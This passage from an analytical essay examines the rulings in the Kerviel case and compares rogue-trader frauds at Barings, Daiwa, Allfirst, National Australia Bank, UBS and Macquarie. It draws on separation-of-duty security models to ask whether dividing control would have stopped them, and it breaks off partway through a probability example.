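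Nathalie Le Roy, the police officer who had investigated the case, raised a more serious challenge. Mediapart reported in May 2015 that she had told an investigating judge she had become certain that Kerviel's superiors must have known about his positions, and that the bank had steered her inquiry. Société Générale called her accusations unjustified and said that press articles had contradicted each of them. Le Roy had also secretly recorded a former prosecutor, Chantal de Leiris, discussing alleged manipulation of the case. De Leiris denied the accusations.

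Le Roy was certain about the managers, but her view was an inference, and some people who were better informed than most had inferred the opposite. Her complaint about the inquiry matters more, because if the bank chose which documents and witnesses the police saw, every court worked from a record that one of the parties had shaped. Kerviel relied on her statements when he applied to reopen his conviction. Jarry and Landauro (2018) reported that the judges refused in September 2018 because he had presented no new facts that would justify a fresh investigation. The bank's lawyer said Kerviel had no further means of challenging the conviction.

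### From €4.9 billion to €1 million

The courts were much more willing to find that the bank was at fault than that it knew. In 2012 the appeal judges had already found that the bank's supervision failed for more than a year, and that this made the fraud possible and contributed to the loss. They still ordered Kerviel to pay for the whole loss. In their view, no law allowed them to reduce the damages owed by someone who had deliberately committed an offence against property, however careless the victim had been.

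The Cour de cassation quashed that part of the ruling on 19 March 2014. It held that when several people's faults have contributed to a loss, judges must decide how far each is liable. The appeal court had not done this, even though it had found the bank at fault. *Faute contre fraude* (Dezeuze, 2016), a lawyer's commentary on the case, ranks the decision among the most remarkable reversals in French criminal case law for decades. The question of damages went to the appeal court in Versailles.

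The Versailles judges had to take Kerviel's guilt as settled. They also dismissed his renewed claim that the bank had instigated the trades. Dufour (2016), in *Affaire Kerviel*, quotes their remark that Kerviel could not explain why the bank would have done so, or why he had gone to such lengths to hide what he was doing. They did not order a new audit of the loss, because the banking supervisor and the bank's auditors had already checked it.

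In judging the bank's conduct, the judges relied on a report by its own inspectors and on the findings of the Commission bancaire, which had reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million in 2008. They concluded that the failings were "managerial choices" that had favoured risk-taking for the sake of profit, not isolated acts of negligence. Kerviel's lawyers later cited this passage before the Cour de cassation (2021). The judges also wrote that, however cunning Kerviel was, such a loss could not have happened without the bank's "woefully inadequate" checks, as translated in Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016). On 23 September 2016 they found him partly responsible and ordered him to pay €1 million.

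That is about one five-thousandth of the loss. It cannot literally measure Kerviel's share of the fault, since the same judges held that his crimes had contributed directly to the damage. Dezeuze called the sum almost symbolic for the bank but crushing for an ordinary person. The judges do not seem to have calculated it, so their finding that the bank's faults played a "major and determining" part is more informative than the figure. They reached that finding without new evidence about the controls, by judging more severely the same two sets of findings that had been available since 2008.

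Kerviel's lawyers blamed part of the loss on the bank's haste in selling the position. They argued that it had shown a loss of only €2.7 billion shortly before the sale. The appeal judges in 2012 held that the bank had no choice but to sell, because keeping the position would have required €20 billion of extra capital. They also cited a theoretical analysis in which waiting would have cost €8 billion on average between late January and early October 2008, and more than €18 billion in October.

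The Versailles ruling also revived the question of the bank's tax deduction for the loss. Orange put the tax benefit at €2.2 billion in *SocGen faces 2.2 bln tax break refund over its responsibility*. By the bank's own account of the law, it could lose the deduction if senior executives had deliberately decided not to set up controls, and the judges' phrase about managerial choices came close to describing such a decision. On the day of the ruling, two ministers asked the tax authority to examine the consequences (Ministère de l'Economie et des Finances, 2016). The bank maintained that no verdict on damages could affect its tax position.

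### The court that said the bank knew

One court did side with Kerviel, at least for a time, on whether the bank knew what he was doing. He had sued over his dismissal, and French law gives an employer two months to begin disciplinary proceedings after it learns of misconduct. On 7 June 2016 a Paris labour tribunal ruled that the bank had acted too late, because it had seen him exceed trading limits and so had known before January 2008. The tribunal awarded him about €450,000, including a bonus for 2007.

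The tribunal's reasoning does not support Kerviel's larger claim. The bank had seen breaches of the desk's limit, but these were small and came from positions visible in its records, so seeing them did not mean it knew about a hidden position of €30 billion. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2018) reversed the decision. It held that the bank's serious failings did not make Kerviel's misconduct any less grave, though it did not find that he had meant to harm the bank.

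On 17 March 2021 the Cour de cassation upheld this result, in what appears to be the most recent ruling in the dispute. It held that the criminal conviction necessarily rested on the bank's not knowing what Kerviel was doing, so the labour judges could not contradict that finding. The bank can therefore cite many rulings that it did not know, but the later courts were largely bound by the earlier ones. It was at the 2010 trial and the 2012 appeal that judges heard the managers and weighed the evidence of what they knew in order to decide Kerviel's guilt.

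### Barings in court

Leeson pleaded guilty in Singapore in December 1995 to deceiving Barings' auditors and cheating the SIMEX exchange, and received six and a half years in prison. His guilty plea meant there was no full trial, so the bank's managers did not face cross-examination in a criminal court about what they had known, and the disagreement between the London and Singapore inquiries remained unresolved.

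The British government applied to disqualify several of Barings' managers from serving as company directors. Some accepted disqualification without a trial, but three contested it: Andrew Tuckey, the deputy chairman, Ron Baker, who was responsible for the business that included Leeson's trading, and Tony Gamby, who was responsible for settlement. In the late 1990s the High Court in London disqualified all three for incompetence, though the government had not accused them of dishonesty. The judge held that directors may delegate work but must still understand the business and supervise the people doing it. Baker could not defend himself by saying that he had not understood how Leeson made his profits, because he had a duty to find out.

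In *Barings v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), the liquidators sued Barings' auditors, and the High Court had to divide the fault. Coopers & Lybrand had already settled, which left Deloitte & Touche, the Singapore office's auditors in the earlier years. The liquidators wanted more than £100 million. The judge found that Deloitte had been negligent in some respects, but he blamed Barings' own management for most of what followed, and Deloitte had to pay only about £1.5 million. As in the Versailles ruling on Kerviel thirteen years later, the deceived company bore nearly all of the loss because its managers had been best placed to stop the employee.

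### What the rulings mean for divided control

A court can decide whether a manager knew something, whether a failure contributed to a loss, and who should pay. The judges in these cases had no reason to ask whether dividing duties differently would have stopped the trader. The Versailles court said that the loss could not have happened without the bank's inadequate checks, but it meant all the failings together. It did not need to decide whether a control on cancelled trades would have been enough, or whether the same managers would have ignored that control too.

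There is little evidence that Kerviel's managers knew about his positions and approved of them. No court found that any manager knew of the hidden billions, and Kerviel's early statements and private messages strongly suggest that none did. Le Roy's allegations leave some doubt about whether the record was complete, but they do not outweigh what Kerviel himself wrote. If the managers had known and approved, a stricter division of clerical work would have changed little, because staff who phoned a supposed counterparty and discovered a false trade would have reported it to people who wanted it left alone. Only someone outside that chain of command, such as a banking supervisor or a risk department with the power to close positions, could have stopped him.

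There is much better evidence that managers tolerated lesser breaches and did not pursue information that reached them. The managers admitted some of this in court, and the appeal judges found a prolonged lack of supervision even as they convicted Kerviel. Independent confirmation of trades would therefore have helped only if the result had gone to someone obliged to act on it. The e-mail about "fictitious operations" had already reached two senior managers, and news of the €1.4 billion surplus had reached a third.

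These managers would probably not have tolerated a position they could see. After Kerviel's Allianz shares were discovered in 2005, they warned him that he could lose his job and excluded the €500,000 profit from his bonus. One of them later said that he would have dismissed Kerviel if he had known about the false trades that hid the shares. Kerviel also expected them to close his position if they saw it, which is why he put so much effort into false trades. A check that proved those trades false would probably have ended the scheme, even under managers as inattentive as his.

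## Other rogue traders, and whether tighter controls stopped the next one

Kerviel's scheme collapsed once colleagues checked his trades with a supposed counterparty. Staff at Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore, had exposed a currency trader the same way six years earlier. The Allfirst case and three others help show which failures at Barings and Société Générale were common, and whether banks that knew about those failures fixed them.

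| Bank and trader | Loss | Hidden for | Tasks the trader held | Who gave way or helped | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daiwa, New York: Toshihide Iguchi | $1.1bn | About 11 years, to 1995 | All five, in practice | Managers who left him in charge of both trading and custody | His own confession |
| Allfirst, Baltimore: John Rusnak | $691m | About 5 years, to 2002 | Executing, recording and explaining; he also supplied market prices | A back-office employee who skipped confirmations; a manager who defended Rusnak | Phone calls to supposed counterparties |
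| National Australia Bank: Luke Duffy and three others | A$360m | Between a few months and more than a year, to January 2004 | Executing and recording | A back office that had stopped checking internal options; unquestioning managers | Junior employees |
| UBS, London: Kweku Adoboli | $2.3bn | Nearly 3 years, to 2011 | Executing, recording and explaining | Operations staff and a junior accountant who accepted his explanations | Accountants' questions, then his own e-mail |

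Iguchi's position was much like Leeson's. He traded US government bonds for Daiwa, a Japanese bank, and also ran the New York department that looked after securities belonging to the bank and its customers. When he lost money, he sold some of these securities and forged the statements that would have shown they were missing. He then had to pay customers interest on the bonds he had sold, so he sold more. A colleague who received the statements directly from the outside custodian would have noticed that securities were missing. In July 1995, five months after Barings collapsed, Iguchi confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president.

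Like Société Générale, the other three banks had separated the back office from trading, so their traders had to find trades that nobody checked or persuade someone not to check them.

### How independent back offices gave way

Rusnak began hiding losses around 1997, after betting wrongly that the yen would rise, according to Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002). Allfirst and its Irish parent commissioned the inquiry, often called the Ludwig report after Promontory's Eugene Ludwig. The investigators had only 30 days, Rusnak refused to speak to them, and they called their report preliminary.

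Rusnak entered false options in pairs. Suppose (the amounts are invented) he recorded selling an option to a bank in Tokyo for a premium of $10 million and buying another from the same bank for the same premium. No cash was due, because the premiums cancelled out. The option he had supposedly sold expired the same day, while the one he had supposedly bought lasted about a month. At the end of the day Allfirst's books therefore showed a $10 million asset and no matching liability, which hid $10 million of real losses. Before the purchased option expired, he entered another pair to replace it.

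The trades made no commercial sense. Two options with such different expiry dates should not have cost the same, and the owner of a valuable option does not normally let it lapse. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day they were traded.

Asking the Tokyo bank to confirm a single pair of trades would have exposed Rusnak. He forged confirmations at first but mostly stopped in September 1998, apparently because he had persuaded a back-office employee that trades with no net payment did not need confirming. Skipping these confirmations also spared the employee from phoning Asia in the middle of the night. The employee said that a meeting of treasury staff had approved the practice in early 2000. The investigators found no one else who supported this claim, and the practice had begun well before then.

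Traders at National Australia Bank entered false trades or rates at about 8 a.m. to alter the previous day's results, which gave them about an hour to reverse the entries before operations staff started checking at 9 a.m. (Association of Corporate Treasurers, 2004). In October 2003 the traders realised that the back office had stopped checking options trades between the bank's own desks, so they could record one side of an internal trade without the other.

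Adoboli used similar gaps at UBS. His desk traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and index futures. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), the front-office system accepted futures trades with a counterparty called "internal", without requiring the name of the other desk or creating a matching entry there. Adoboli also recorded real futures trades late and invented ETF trades, some with deferred settlement dates or off-market prices. Kerviel had used placeholder counterparties, deferred dates and off-market prices for the same purposes.

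Confirming a trade establishes only that it exists. Somebody also has to value it, and at Allfirst some of the values came from the trader, Rusnak. In 2000 a risk analyst built a spreadsheet that took exchange rates from Rusnak's computer. The analyst explained that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate data feed to the back office. A colleague who reviewed the arrangement called it "a failed procedure."

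Early the next year the reviewer and her successor opened the spreadsheet and found that the yen and euro figures did not come straight from the data provider. Allfirst changed the system in October 2001, fourteen months after the reviewer's warning. Rusnak had used the gap, but nobody examined whether he had.

Rusnak also corrupted the bank's main measure of his risk, value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose in all but the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. The employee who calculated it relied on a list of late-day trades from Rusnak's computer, and Rusnak put false trades on the list to make his position look smaller. In one three-month period, such trades appeared on 52 of the 58 days that the parent bank's staff sampled. Comparing the list with the next day's records would have exposed them.

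At UBS, the weak point was the checking of explanations for discrepancies. The Financial Services Authority found that operations staff saw their job as helping traders to clear discrepancies. In August 2011, Adoboli's manager learned that some internal futures trades had no counterparty. Adoboli said he was building a position for a client and had been too busy to enter the ETF trades, so he had entered futures instead. Managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but they did not check whether his explanation was true.

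The month-end accounts for July contained a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs from Adoboli's desk. On 24 August, UBS formally asked him to explain it. A risk committee then concluded that no money was at risk, and Adoboli cleared the discrepancy a week later. During August he also asked the accountants who validated traders' results to set aside profits and losses totalling $1.6 billion, supposedly because of booking errors and delays. A junior accountant did not adequately question these requests or refer them to a superior.

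### Why control staff did not insist

Rusnak bullied the back office. Documents from 1999 describe him threatening to have its staff fired. The head of the back office collected e-mails about his behaviour and took them to the treasurer, David Cronin, who called a meeting and asked everyone to be respectful. The back office was independent of Rusnak, but its head and the head of trading both reported to Cronin, who was responsible both for making trading profitable and for controlling it. Back-office staff believed that managers favoured traders because traders made the money.

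At UBS, some middle-office staff hoped to become traders, which the Financial Services Authority thought may have led them to side with the front office. This is conjecture about motive, since the investigation behind the notice made no findings about individuals. There is firmer evidence that junior staff did not look further into discrepancies on Adoboli's desk because it had long produced so many that they expected them.

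Pay gave the traders a motive. Rusnak received 30 per cent of any profit above five times his salary, and his bonuses for 1998 to 2000 came to about $329,000. National Australia Bank's traders hid losses partly to protect their bonuses, according to the Irish Examiner's *"Weakness in control procedures at NAB" says PWC*. The bank paid them A$790,000 in September 2003.

Bonuses do not explain why colleagues and managers missed the schemes. Rusnak's superiors had little to gain from his apparent profits, because their bonuses depended on the whole bank's results. Most traders who receive bonuses do not commit fraud.

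Huffington Post's *UBS Fined £29.7m Over Rogue Trader Kweku Adoboli* (2012) reported that Adoboli blamed UBS's culture at his trial. The jury convicted him of two counts of fraud but acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. Some evidence supported his complaint about the culture. The desk broke its risk limits four times in under a month in mid-2011, and nobody disciplined the traders. On one occasion the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit while reminding it to ask permission before exceeding the limit.

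Australia's banking regulator, APRA, similarly found a "profit is king" attitude in National Australia Bank's front office, according to *NAB releases Apra report*. PwC had reached many of the same conclusions in a report for the bank. Catherine Walter, a director of the bank, wrote to the board that nobody could present PwC's work as independent, in a letter the Parliament of Australia later published. APRA's findings therefore lend PwC's conclusions some support, although APRA had its own record to defend. It had raised concerns about risk management with the board in January 2003, a year before the loss came to light, according to Financial Standard's *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003* (2004).

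Culture is a hard explanation to test, because almost any bank's culture looks bad after a large fraud. The claim that staff expected the desk's records not to match is easier to test and suggests a more specific remedy, such as requiring a senior person to review any desk with an unusual number of discrepancies.

### How Rusnak found the cash

Leeson depended on cash from London, but Rusnak found ways to need less cash from his own bank. From 1999 he did most of his real trading through accounts with large banks, which combined his currency trades and settled them once a month. The banks asked for no collateral in the meantime, so he had up to a month to prepare for each payment.

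In 2001 managers told Rusnak to use less of Allfirst's funding. He responded by selling five genuine options to banks for a total of $300 million, on terms that made the options valuable to the buyers from the start. Allfirst received the cash immediately but would probably have to pay it back later, so the sales worked like loans. He told one of the banks, "we need to outsource our balance sheet funding." He then entered false trades that made it appear Allfirst had bought the options back, which removed the debts from its books.

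The hidden loss grew from $301 million at the end of 2000 to $674 million a year later. Allfirst's payment staff could not have prevented this by refusing to send Rusnak money, because other banks were supplying it. To find the debts, someone had to ask those banks what Allfirst owed them. Citigroup later dismissed two traders linked to the losses. According to *Citi traders sacked as Allfirst probe continues*, traders elsewhere thought the two were dismissed over what they had spent entertaining Rusnak.

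### What happened when someone checked

In early December 2001 a back-office supervisor at Allfirst saw two option tickets without confirmations. He said he told the employee responsible to confirm them and all similar trades, but the employee remembered a vaguer instruction. On 30 January 2002, after hearing that the treasurer was closing Rusnak's positions, the supervisor checked again and found the same problem. The employee then went through the tickets and found twelve unconfirmed trades.

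That night the employee phoned the supposed counterparties in Asia, who either had no record of the options or did not trade them at all. Rusnak promised to get confirmations and left twelve on the employee's desk by Friday morning. Investigators later found that he had made them on his computer and stored them in a file called "fake docs". The back office thought they looked false and insisted on confirming the trades by phone. Rusnak's manager warned that if the scrutiny drove Rusnak to resign, the back office would lose jobs. Staff stayed until after midnight on Sunday to make the calls, and on Monday Rusnak did not come to work.

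A check that the back office had skipped for years exposed Rusnak within five days. Internal auditors might have caught him in August 2000, when the hidden loss was between $90 million and $301 million. They sampled 25 transactions, but only one was a currency option, and it happened to be real. About half of the 63 currency options then on the books were false, so checking one left about a 50 per cent chance of finding no false ones. Checking five would have reduced that chance to about 3 per cent.

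Junior employees also exposed the traders at National Australia Bank, according to Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture*. How long the scheme lasted is less certain. The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes* reported PwC's figure of up to three months, but a bank official quoted in *NAB scandal highlights op risks in trading, yet again* said the trading had begun at least a year earlier than the bank first thought. The difference may be partly because traders can conceal small amounts long before the loss becomes large.

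### What Société Générale changed

Banks had been slow to act on earlier cases. A year after Rusnak's fraud, bankers and advisory bodies were still discussing the main recommendations, and few banks had taken concrete steps, according to *Rusnak lessons still unheeded*. National Australia Bank then lost money on currency options. According to *NAB to reopen options desk*, the bank needed tighter control of confirmations and a reliable source for the rates it used to value trades before it could reopen the desk. Allfirst had lacked both. APRA closed the last of National Australia Bank's remedial actions only in late 2006, according to *NAB puts foreign currency trading option issue to bed* (Tyson-Chan, 2006).

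Société Générale moved faster, choosing ten urgent repairs within days of discovering Kerviel's positions. At the end of April 2008, PwC reviewed their progress in businesses that employed 41 per cent of the investment bank's traders. Several of the new controls addressed gaps that Kerviel had used.

| New control | Progress by 30 April 2008 |
|---|---|
| Check on cancelled and modified trades | Running in the equities division; in fixed income, running for cancellations only |
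| Check on trades with deferred start dates | Running in equities; not running in fixed income |
| Confirmation of trades within the group | Running |
| Limits on gross positions | Running in fixed income; still unfinished in equities, where Kerviel had worked |
| Check on margin payments for each trading unit | Not running, because of technical problems |
| Removing traders' ability to change middle-office records | Finished in one of three systems |
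| Minimum consecutive holiday | Running, but with a minimum of five days in Asia and ten elsewhere |

PwC counted a control as running if it was operating and left some record, even an imperfect one. It did not assess whether the controls would work. The lack of a control on margin was serious, because Kerviel could not have altered the margin figures. The bank was looking for another way to monitor cash.

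The bank also planned a longer programme, due to take two or three years. It would create a product control group to combine the work of seven departments, calculate each desk's profit independently, and check that the profit made sense given the desk's positions. A separate team would collect warning signs from across the bank and test software that looked for unusual behaviour. Kerviel had been able to answer each query separately because nobody had an overview, and these plans addressed that gap.

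The plans did less to change who explained a discrepancy. PwC noted that the front office alone still broke down each day's result by cause, and advised the bank to consider involving control staff. After the Eurex letters, the bank also rewrote its procedure for answering exchanges. A front-office supervisor now had to approve the information in each reply, but control staff approved it only when someone judged that appropriate. The supervisor's approval would stop a trader from drafting an answer without his manager's knowledge, but it would not help much if the manager believed him, as Kerviel's managers had.

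### UBS had already reviewed the risk

UBS had more warning than any of the other banks. In March 2008 the Financial Services Authority advised firms on controls against rogue traders, and in July UBS's operational risk staff reviewed the bank with the Société Générale case in mind. They concluded that a trader could not systematically exploit UBS's controls for long, but they also found that reports on cancelled and amended trades were ineffective, supervisors lacked useful information, and control staff did not challenge traders enough. There was also a suggestion to examine the ETF business separately because of its complexity.

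Adoboli began hiding trades in that business in December 2008.

Two years later the same department judged that UBS had dealt with these weaknesses. It believed that new software, the Supervisory Control Portal, would help supervisors spot abnormal trading, and that communication and training had addressed the reluctance to challenge traders. It decided not to review the ETF business separately because internal auditors had recently covered the desk. European supervisors had issued guidance on operational risk in trading that year.

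UBS intended the portal to give each supervisor a list of cancelled, amended and late trades, a control that Société Générale had lacked. But when Adoboli's desk moved to another division in April 2011, the list of ETF trades kept going to his former supervisor. The list of futures trades did not work until 26 August 2011, and after that it went only to the traders on the desk. Operations staff could flag items for a supervisor's attention, but apparently never did.

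In June 2010 UBS's internal auditors found that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. They classed this as a medium risk, so the board's committees did not hear about it. The rules also let the auditors close such issues on documentary evidence, without testing the fix. In July 2011 they raised a more serious concern about the data behind the portal's alerts, with a deadline of 31 December, but UBS discovered the loss on 14 September.

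The regulator had some responsibility too, because UBS had shown it the findings of the 2008 review and it had been satisfied with the proposed fixes. UBS settled early for a reduced fine of £29.7 million, so no tribunal tested the regulator's account. Still, that account includes the regulator's earlier approval, and an outside firm had investigated the controls at the request of the British and Swiss supervisors.

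The UBS case suggests that a bank can buy software, train its staff and record a weakness as fixed without checking that reports of cancelled trades reach the right person. Adoboli's supervisor did not receive one, so the case is poor evidence on whether a working report can catch a rogue trader. Even working reports might not have been enough, because staff accepted Adoboli's explanation when UBS's reconciliations found some of his false trades.

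Such schemes have continued on a smaller scale. In November 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank, £13 million over fictitious trades by a metals trader, Travis Klein. He recorded more than 400 of them between June 2020 and February 2022 to hide his losses, and unwinding them cost the bank about $58 million. Better controls may have limited the loss, or Klein may simply have taken smaller risks.

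### The frauds that controls stopped

All six schemes, including those at Barings and Société Générale, got past the controls, so comparing them cannot show how often controls work. If a clerk questions a trader's first false entry and the bank dismisses the trader over a £50,000 loss, a public inquiry is unlikely.

This makes it easy to misread the fact that four of the six banks had nominally independent back offices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2,000 traders at banks with divided duties try to hide a loss, and one in 500 succeeds for long enough to cause a disaster. Suppose also that ten traders who run their own settlement try, and one in five succeeds. The public would learn of four disasters at banks with divided duties and two at the others, even though dividing the duties made each attempt a hundred times less likely to cause one. The counts would be the same if only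 20 traders at banks with divided duties tried and one in five succeeded, but then dividing the duties would have achieved nothing. We would need to know how many traders tried at each group of banks to tell which case is true.

The length of the schemes does not settle the question either. Iguchi and Leeson both controlled trading and settlement, but Iguchi lasted about eleven years and Leeson less than three. Rusnak, who faced a separate back office, lasted about five.

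Iguchi, Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli all worked in settlement or support jobs before they traded. Many honest traders may have started in the same jobs, so the six cases cannot show whether former support staff are more likely to commit fraud, and they do not establish that banks should forbid such moves. Rusnak, who came to Allfirst as an experienced options trader, also found the gaps in its controls.

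Investigators also tend to look for missed warnings at banks that have already lost money, so the weaknesses they find may be common in places where nobody exploits them. At Société Générale, for example, the fixed-income division had so many unreconciled deferred-start trades that staff could not run the new check on them, but Kerviel had worked in equities.

Comparing different checks on the same trader avoids some of these problems, because it does not require knowing how many other traders tried. Leeson, Rusnak and Kerviel all satisfied colleagues with forged documents, but Rusnak's and Kerviel's schemes ended within days of someone contacting the supposed counterparties directly, and Leeson fled less than three weeks after a clerk from London began reconciling his books. This comparison could still miss a trader with an accomplice at the other bank, who might pass such a check and never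 be discovered.

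## What formal models and experiments say about dividing control

The cases can't show exactly what changing one rule would have done, because no bank faced the same fraud under different rules. Formal models can show this, within their assumptions. Computer scientists have stated the rules for dividing control most precisely, because a program enforces only what somebody has written down, while a clerk may also refuse to process something that merely looks odd.

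### Two keys, and what they lock

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One, separation of privilege, is the idea that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people can keep the keys and "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way.

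In Singapore, Leeson controlled both the trading and the settlement records. At Société Générale, Kerviel wanted to keep his desk's measured risk down, and he could do that alone by entering a false trade. The payment staff had a separate control that he lacked, but it protected the bank's money, which he was not trying to take.

Another of the eight principles addresses this weakness. A secure system should refuse access unless somebody has given permission, rather than grant it until somebody objects. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that this makes mistakes easier to find, because an honest user who is wrongly refused will complain, while a dishonest user who is wrongly admitted will keep quiet.

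Société Générale did the opposite, letting a trade reduce the recorded risk from the moment of entry until somebody queried it. If the system had ignored every offsetting trade until the other party confirmed it, none of Kerviel's 947 false offsets would have lowered his desk's figure, and the desk would have appeared to be over its limit the same day. But an honest trader who sold to a new client would also have appeared to be carrying an unhedged position until the confirmation arrived, and some confirmations at that time took weeks. The bank would have needed faster confirmations or higher temporary limits.

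Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access to every object, including during maintenance and recovery, and distrusted shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. Leeson's cross trades were genuine on the exchange floor, but his staff changed the prices afterwards. Kerviel's cancellations went through unchecked. At both banks, staff could change an entry after the point when someone might have checked it.

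### Records that agree with each other

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought business practice into computer security research in 1987. That research had concentrated on keeping secrets, as the armed forces wanted, while businesses cared more about whether their records were correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their proposal as separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions".

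In a well-formed transaction, a user can change records only by running an approved program that takes the records from one correct state to another. A program that records a payment, for instance, must reduce cash and change some other account by the same amount. Clark and Wilson also wanted the system to list which users could run which programs on which data.

Automated checks would have stopped some of the false entries. A program that recorded trades between companies in the same group could have required a matching entry in the other company's books, which Kerviel's trades with ClickOptions lacked. It could also have rejected trades entered without a counterparty. At Barings, a program that took prices directly from the exchange would not have let settlement staff substitute their own.

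A false record can be well formed. If a trader disguises a loss as a client's debt, the books still balance, and a computer cannot check whether the client exists. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, by Nash and Poland, explains that businesses cannot normally verify directly that their records match the outside world, so they have different people perform the parts of each operation. Businesses hope that someone who handles the goods, the invoice or the bank statement will notice a false entry.

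### Fixed roles and separation on each record

The simplest way to divide duties is by job. A task needs at least *k* people if no group of *k* − 1 holds all the permissions to complete it. Leeson could do most of what he did in Singapore alone, so *k* was 1. Giving settlement to somebody else would have raised *k* to 2.

Nash and Poland thought in 1990 that fixed roles were too rigid for many offices. In their example, fixed roles mean that only clerks enter invoices, only purchasing officers verify them against the goods received, and only supervisors authorise payment. In practice, a purchasing officer with nothing to do will help the clerks with a backlog. The office allows this, but it forbids him to verify an invoice he entered himself. So they proposed that a person may perform a step on a record if he has authority for that kind of step and has performed no other step on that record.

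In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) showed how a computer could enforce a division of duties. In the paper's example, one person prepares a voucher for a cheque, a supervisor approves it and a third person issues the cheque. Each voucher lists the people who have handled it, like the signatures on a paper form. If Tom prepares a voucher and Dick approves it, the system does not let Tom issue the cheque, but he may issue one that somebody else prepared.

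The system therefore needs a record of who did what. Without one, a clerk could enter a trade on Friday, move to the checking team on Monday and approve it himself, though he never held both permissions at once. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr showed that the widely used role-based method of managing permissions cannot express Nash and Poland's rule, and proposed adding a history to the method. In *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, Simon (1997) found no single accepted meaning of "separation of duty", so a firm that claims to separate duties may only have given people different job titles.

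Applied to the two traders, the rules would probably have had these effects:

| Rule | Leeson | Kerviel |
|---|---|---|
| A second signature on payments | Little effect if the signatory worked for him; London could already refuse to pay | None, because the bank really owed the money |
| Offsets count only after independent confirmation | Would have blocked the false evening trades that shrank his position | Would have blocked the false offsetting trades, but not the false provisions |
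| Well-formed transactions | Would have stopped staff from changing the price of a cross trade | Would have blocked trades with no named counterparty, and those within the group that had no matching entry |
| Fixed roles | Would have removed him from settlement | None; he was already outside settlement |
| Separation on each record | Would have stopped him from approving what he had started, unless clerks lent him their names | Would have required another person to cancel his trades |

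The last row depends on how people behave when the rule gets in their way. Nash and Poland warned that staff will break rules that stop work, for example by borrowing a colleague's password at lunchtime. They suggested letting a second person rerun a step and replace the first person's signature with his own. Sandhu also wanted to let a supervisor who had prepared a voucher ask a clerk to take responsibility for that step, without re-entering anything, so that the supervisor could then approve the voucher. This is sensible in an honest office, but the Singapore inspectors found that Leeson dominated his staff, so it would have let him get the second signature just by asking.

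Sandhu calculated that defrauding the company would take two clerks and a supervisor acting together. This is true only if each of them checks what they sign, because one dishonest person can commit the fraud alone if the other two assume that someone else has checked.

Dividing control over each record has another limit, which matters more for Kerviel. His real futures trades were correctly booked, so checking them one at a time would have revealed nothing false. The breach was in their total, which no rule about individual records can catch.

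Sandhu distinguished short-lived records, such as vouchers, from lasting ones, such as accounts. The computer can list everyone who has handled a voucher, but an account may receive hundreds of entries, and the firm could not operate if each required a different person. He proposed recording only who had opened an account and barring that person from approving cheques drawn on it. This rule would have fitted account 88888, since Leeson both opened it and made entries in it. The rule does not limit an account's size, so the firm still needs a limit on the total and someone other than the trader to monitor it.

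Sandhu wanted the same division among the people who write and install software that makes the decision in place of a clerk. No single programmer should be able to change the programs that prepare, approve and issue a cheque. The Allfirst case suggests that this rule should also cover data, since the analyst who checked Rusnak's values had built her own spreadsheet but filled it with rates from his computer.

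### Paying a supervisor not to collude

All these rules depend on the second person not being on the trader's side. The RGL250, a hand-held device from the 1980s that Nash and Poland describe, was meant to make collusion less likely. It produced a code proving that a payment instruction was authentic, but only after one officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team had approved the instruction. Each day managers activated one or two officers from each team. A dishonest officer therefore needed a partner in the other team, and could not always count on having the same one. Several thousand devices were in use.

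In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole models the incentives of a worker and a supervisor employed by the same owner. The owner sees how much the worker produces but not whether the job was easy or hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof, which he can hide but not forge. If the job was easy, the worker wants the proof hidden so that he can earn the reward for a hard job with little effort. He will share that gain with a supervisor who keeps quiet.

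The owner can prevent bribery by making it worth more to the supervisor to report than to stay silent. Suppose (the figures are invented) a trader expects a £300,000 bonus if a clerk hides a discrepancy. The trader could offer the clerk all of it. A secret payment is risky and hard to enforce, so suppose the clerk values each pound offered at only 40p. Reporting must then be worth at least £120,000 to the clerk. If the bank cuts the trader's bonus to £100,000, that minimum falls to £40,000. The bank can also send the evidence to a second clerk, whom the trader would have to bribe as well.

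Fear and ambition can make control staff more likely to keep quiet, even if nobody bribes them. Rusnak threatened to have back-office staff fired, and some of UBS's middle-office staff hoped for jobs as traders. A bank can weaken both motives by giving control staff their own managers and career paths.

Tirole's model fits most of the evidence on rogue traders poorly, however, because it assumes that the supervisor understands the proof he is hiding. Most control staff at Société Générale saw a discrepancy and believed an innocent explanation for it, so Kerviel did not need to bribe them to stay silent. A large reward for reporting fraud would have had little effect on an accountant who thought he was looking at a mistyped name, but a reward for finding the cause of a discrepancy might have helped.

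### Why five checks can be little better than one

The same false explanation can fool many honest people at once. The arithmetic here uses invented figures to show how much difference this makes.

Suppose a false trade must pass five checks, each of which misses it 20 per cent of the time. If the checks are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all five miss it is

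0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about 0.03 per cent. Roughly one false trade in 3,000 gets through.

Now suppose that in 10 per cent of cases all five checkers ask the trader about the anomaly and accept his answer. In the other 90 per cent they work independently, as before. The chance of getting through is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 = 0.1003,

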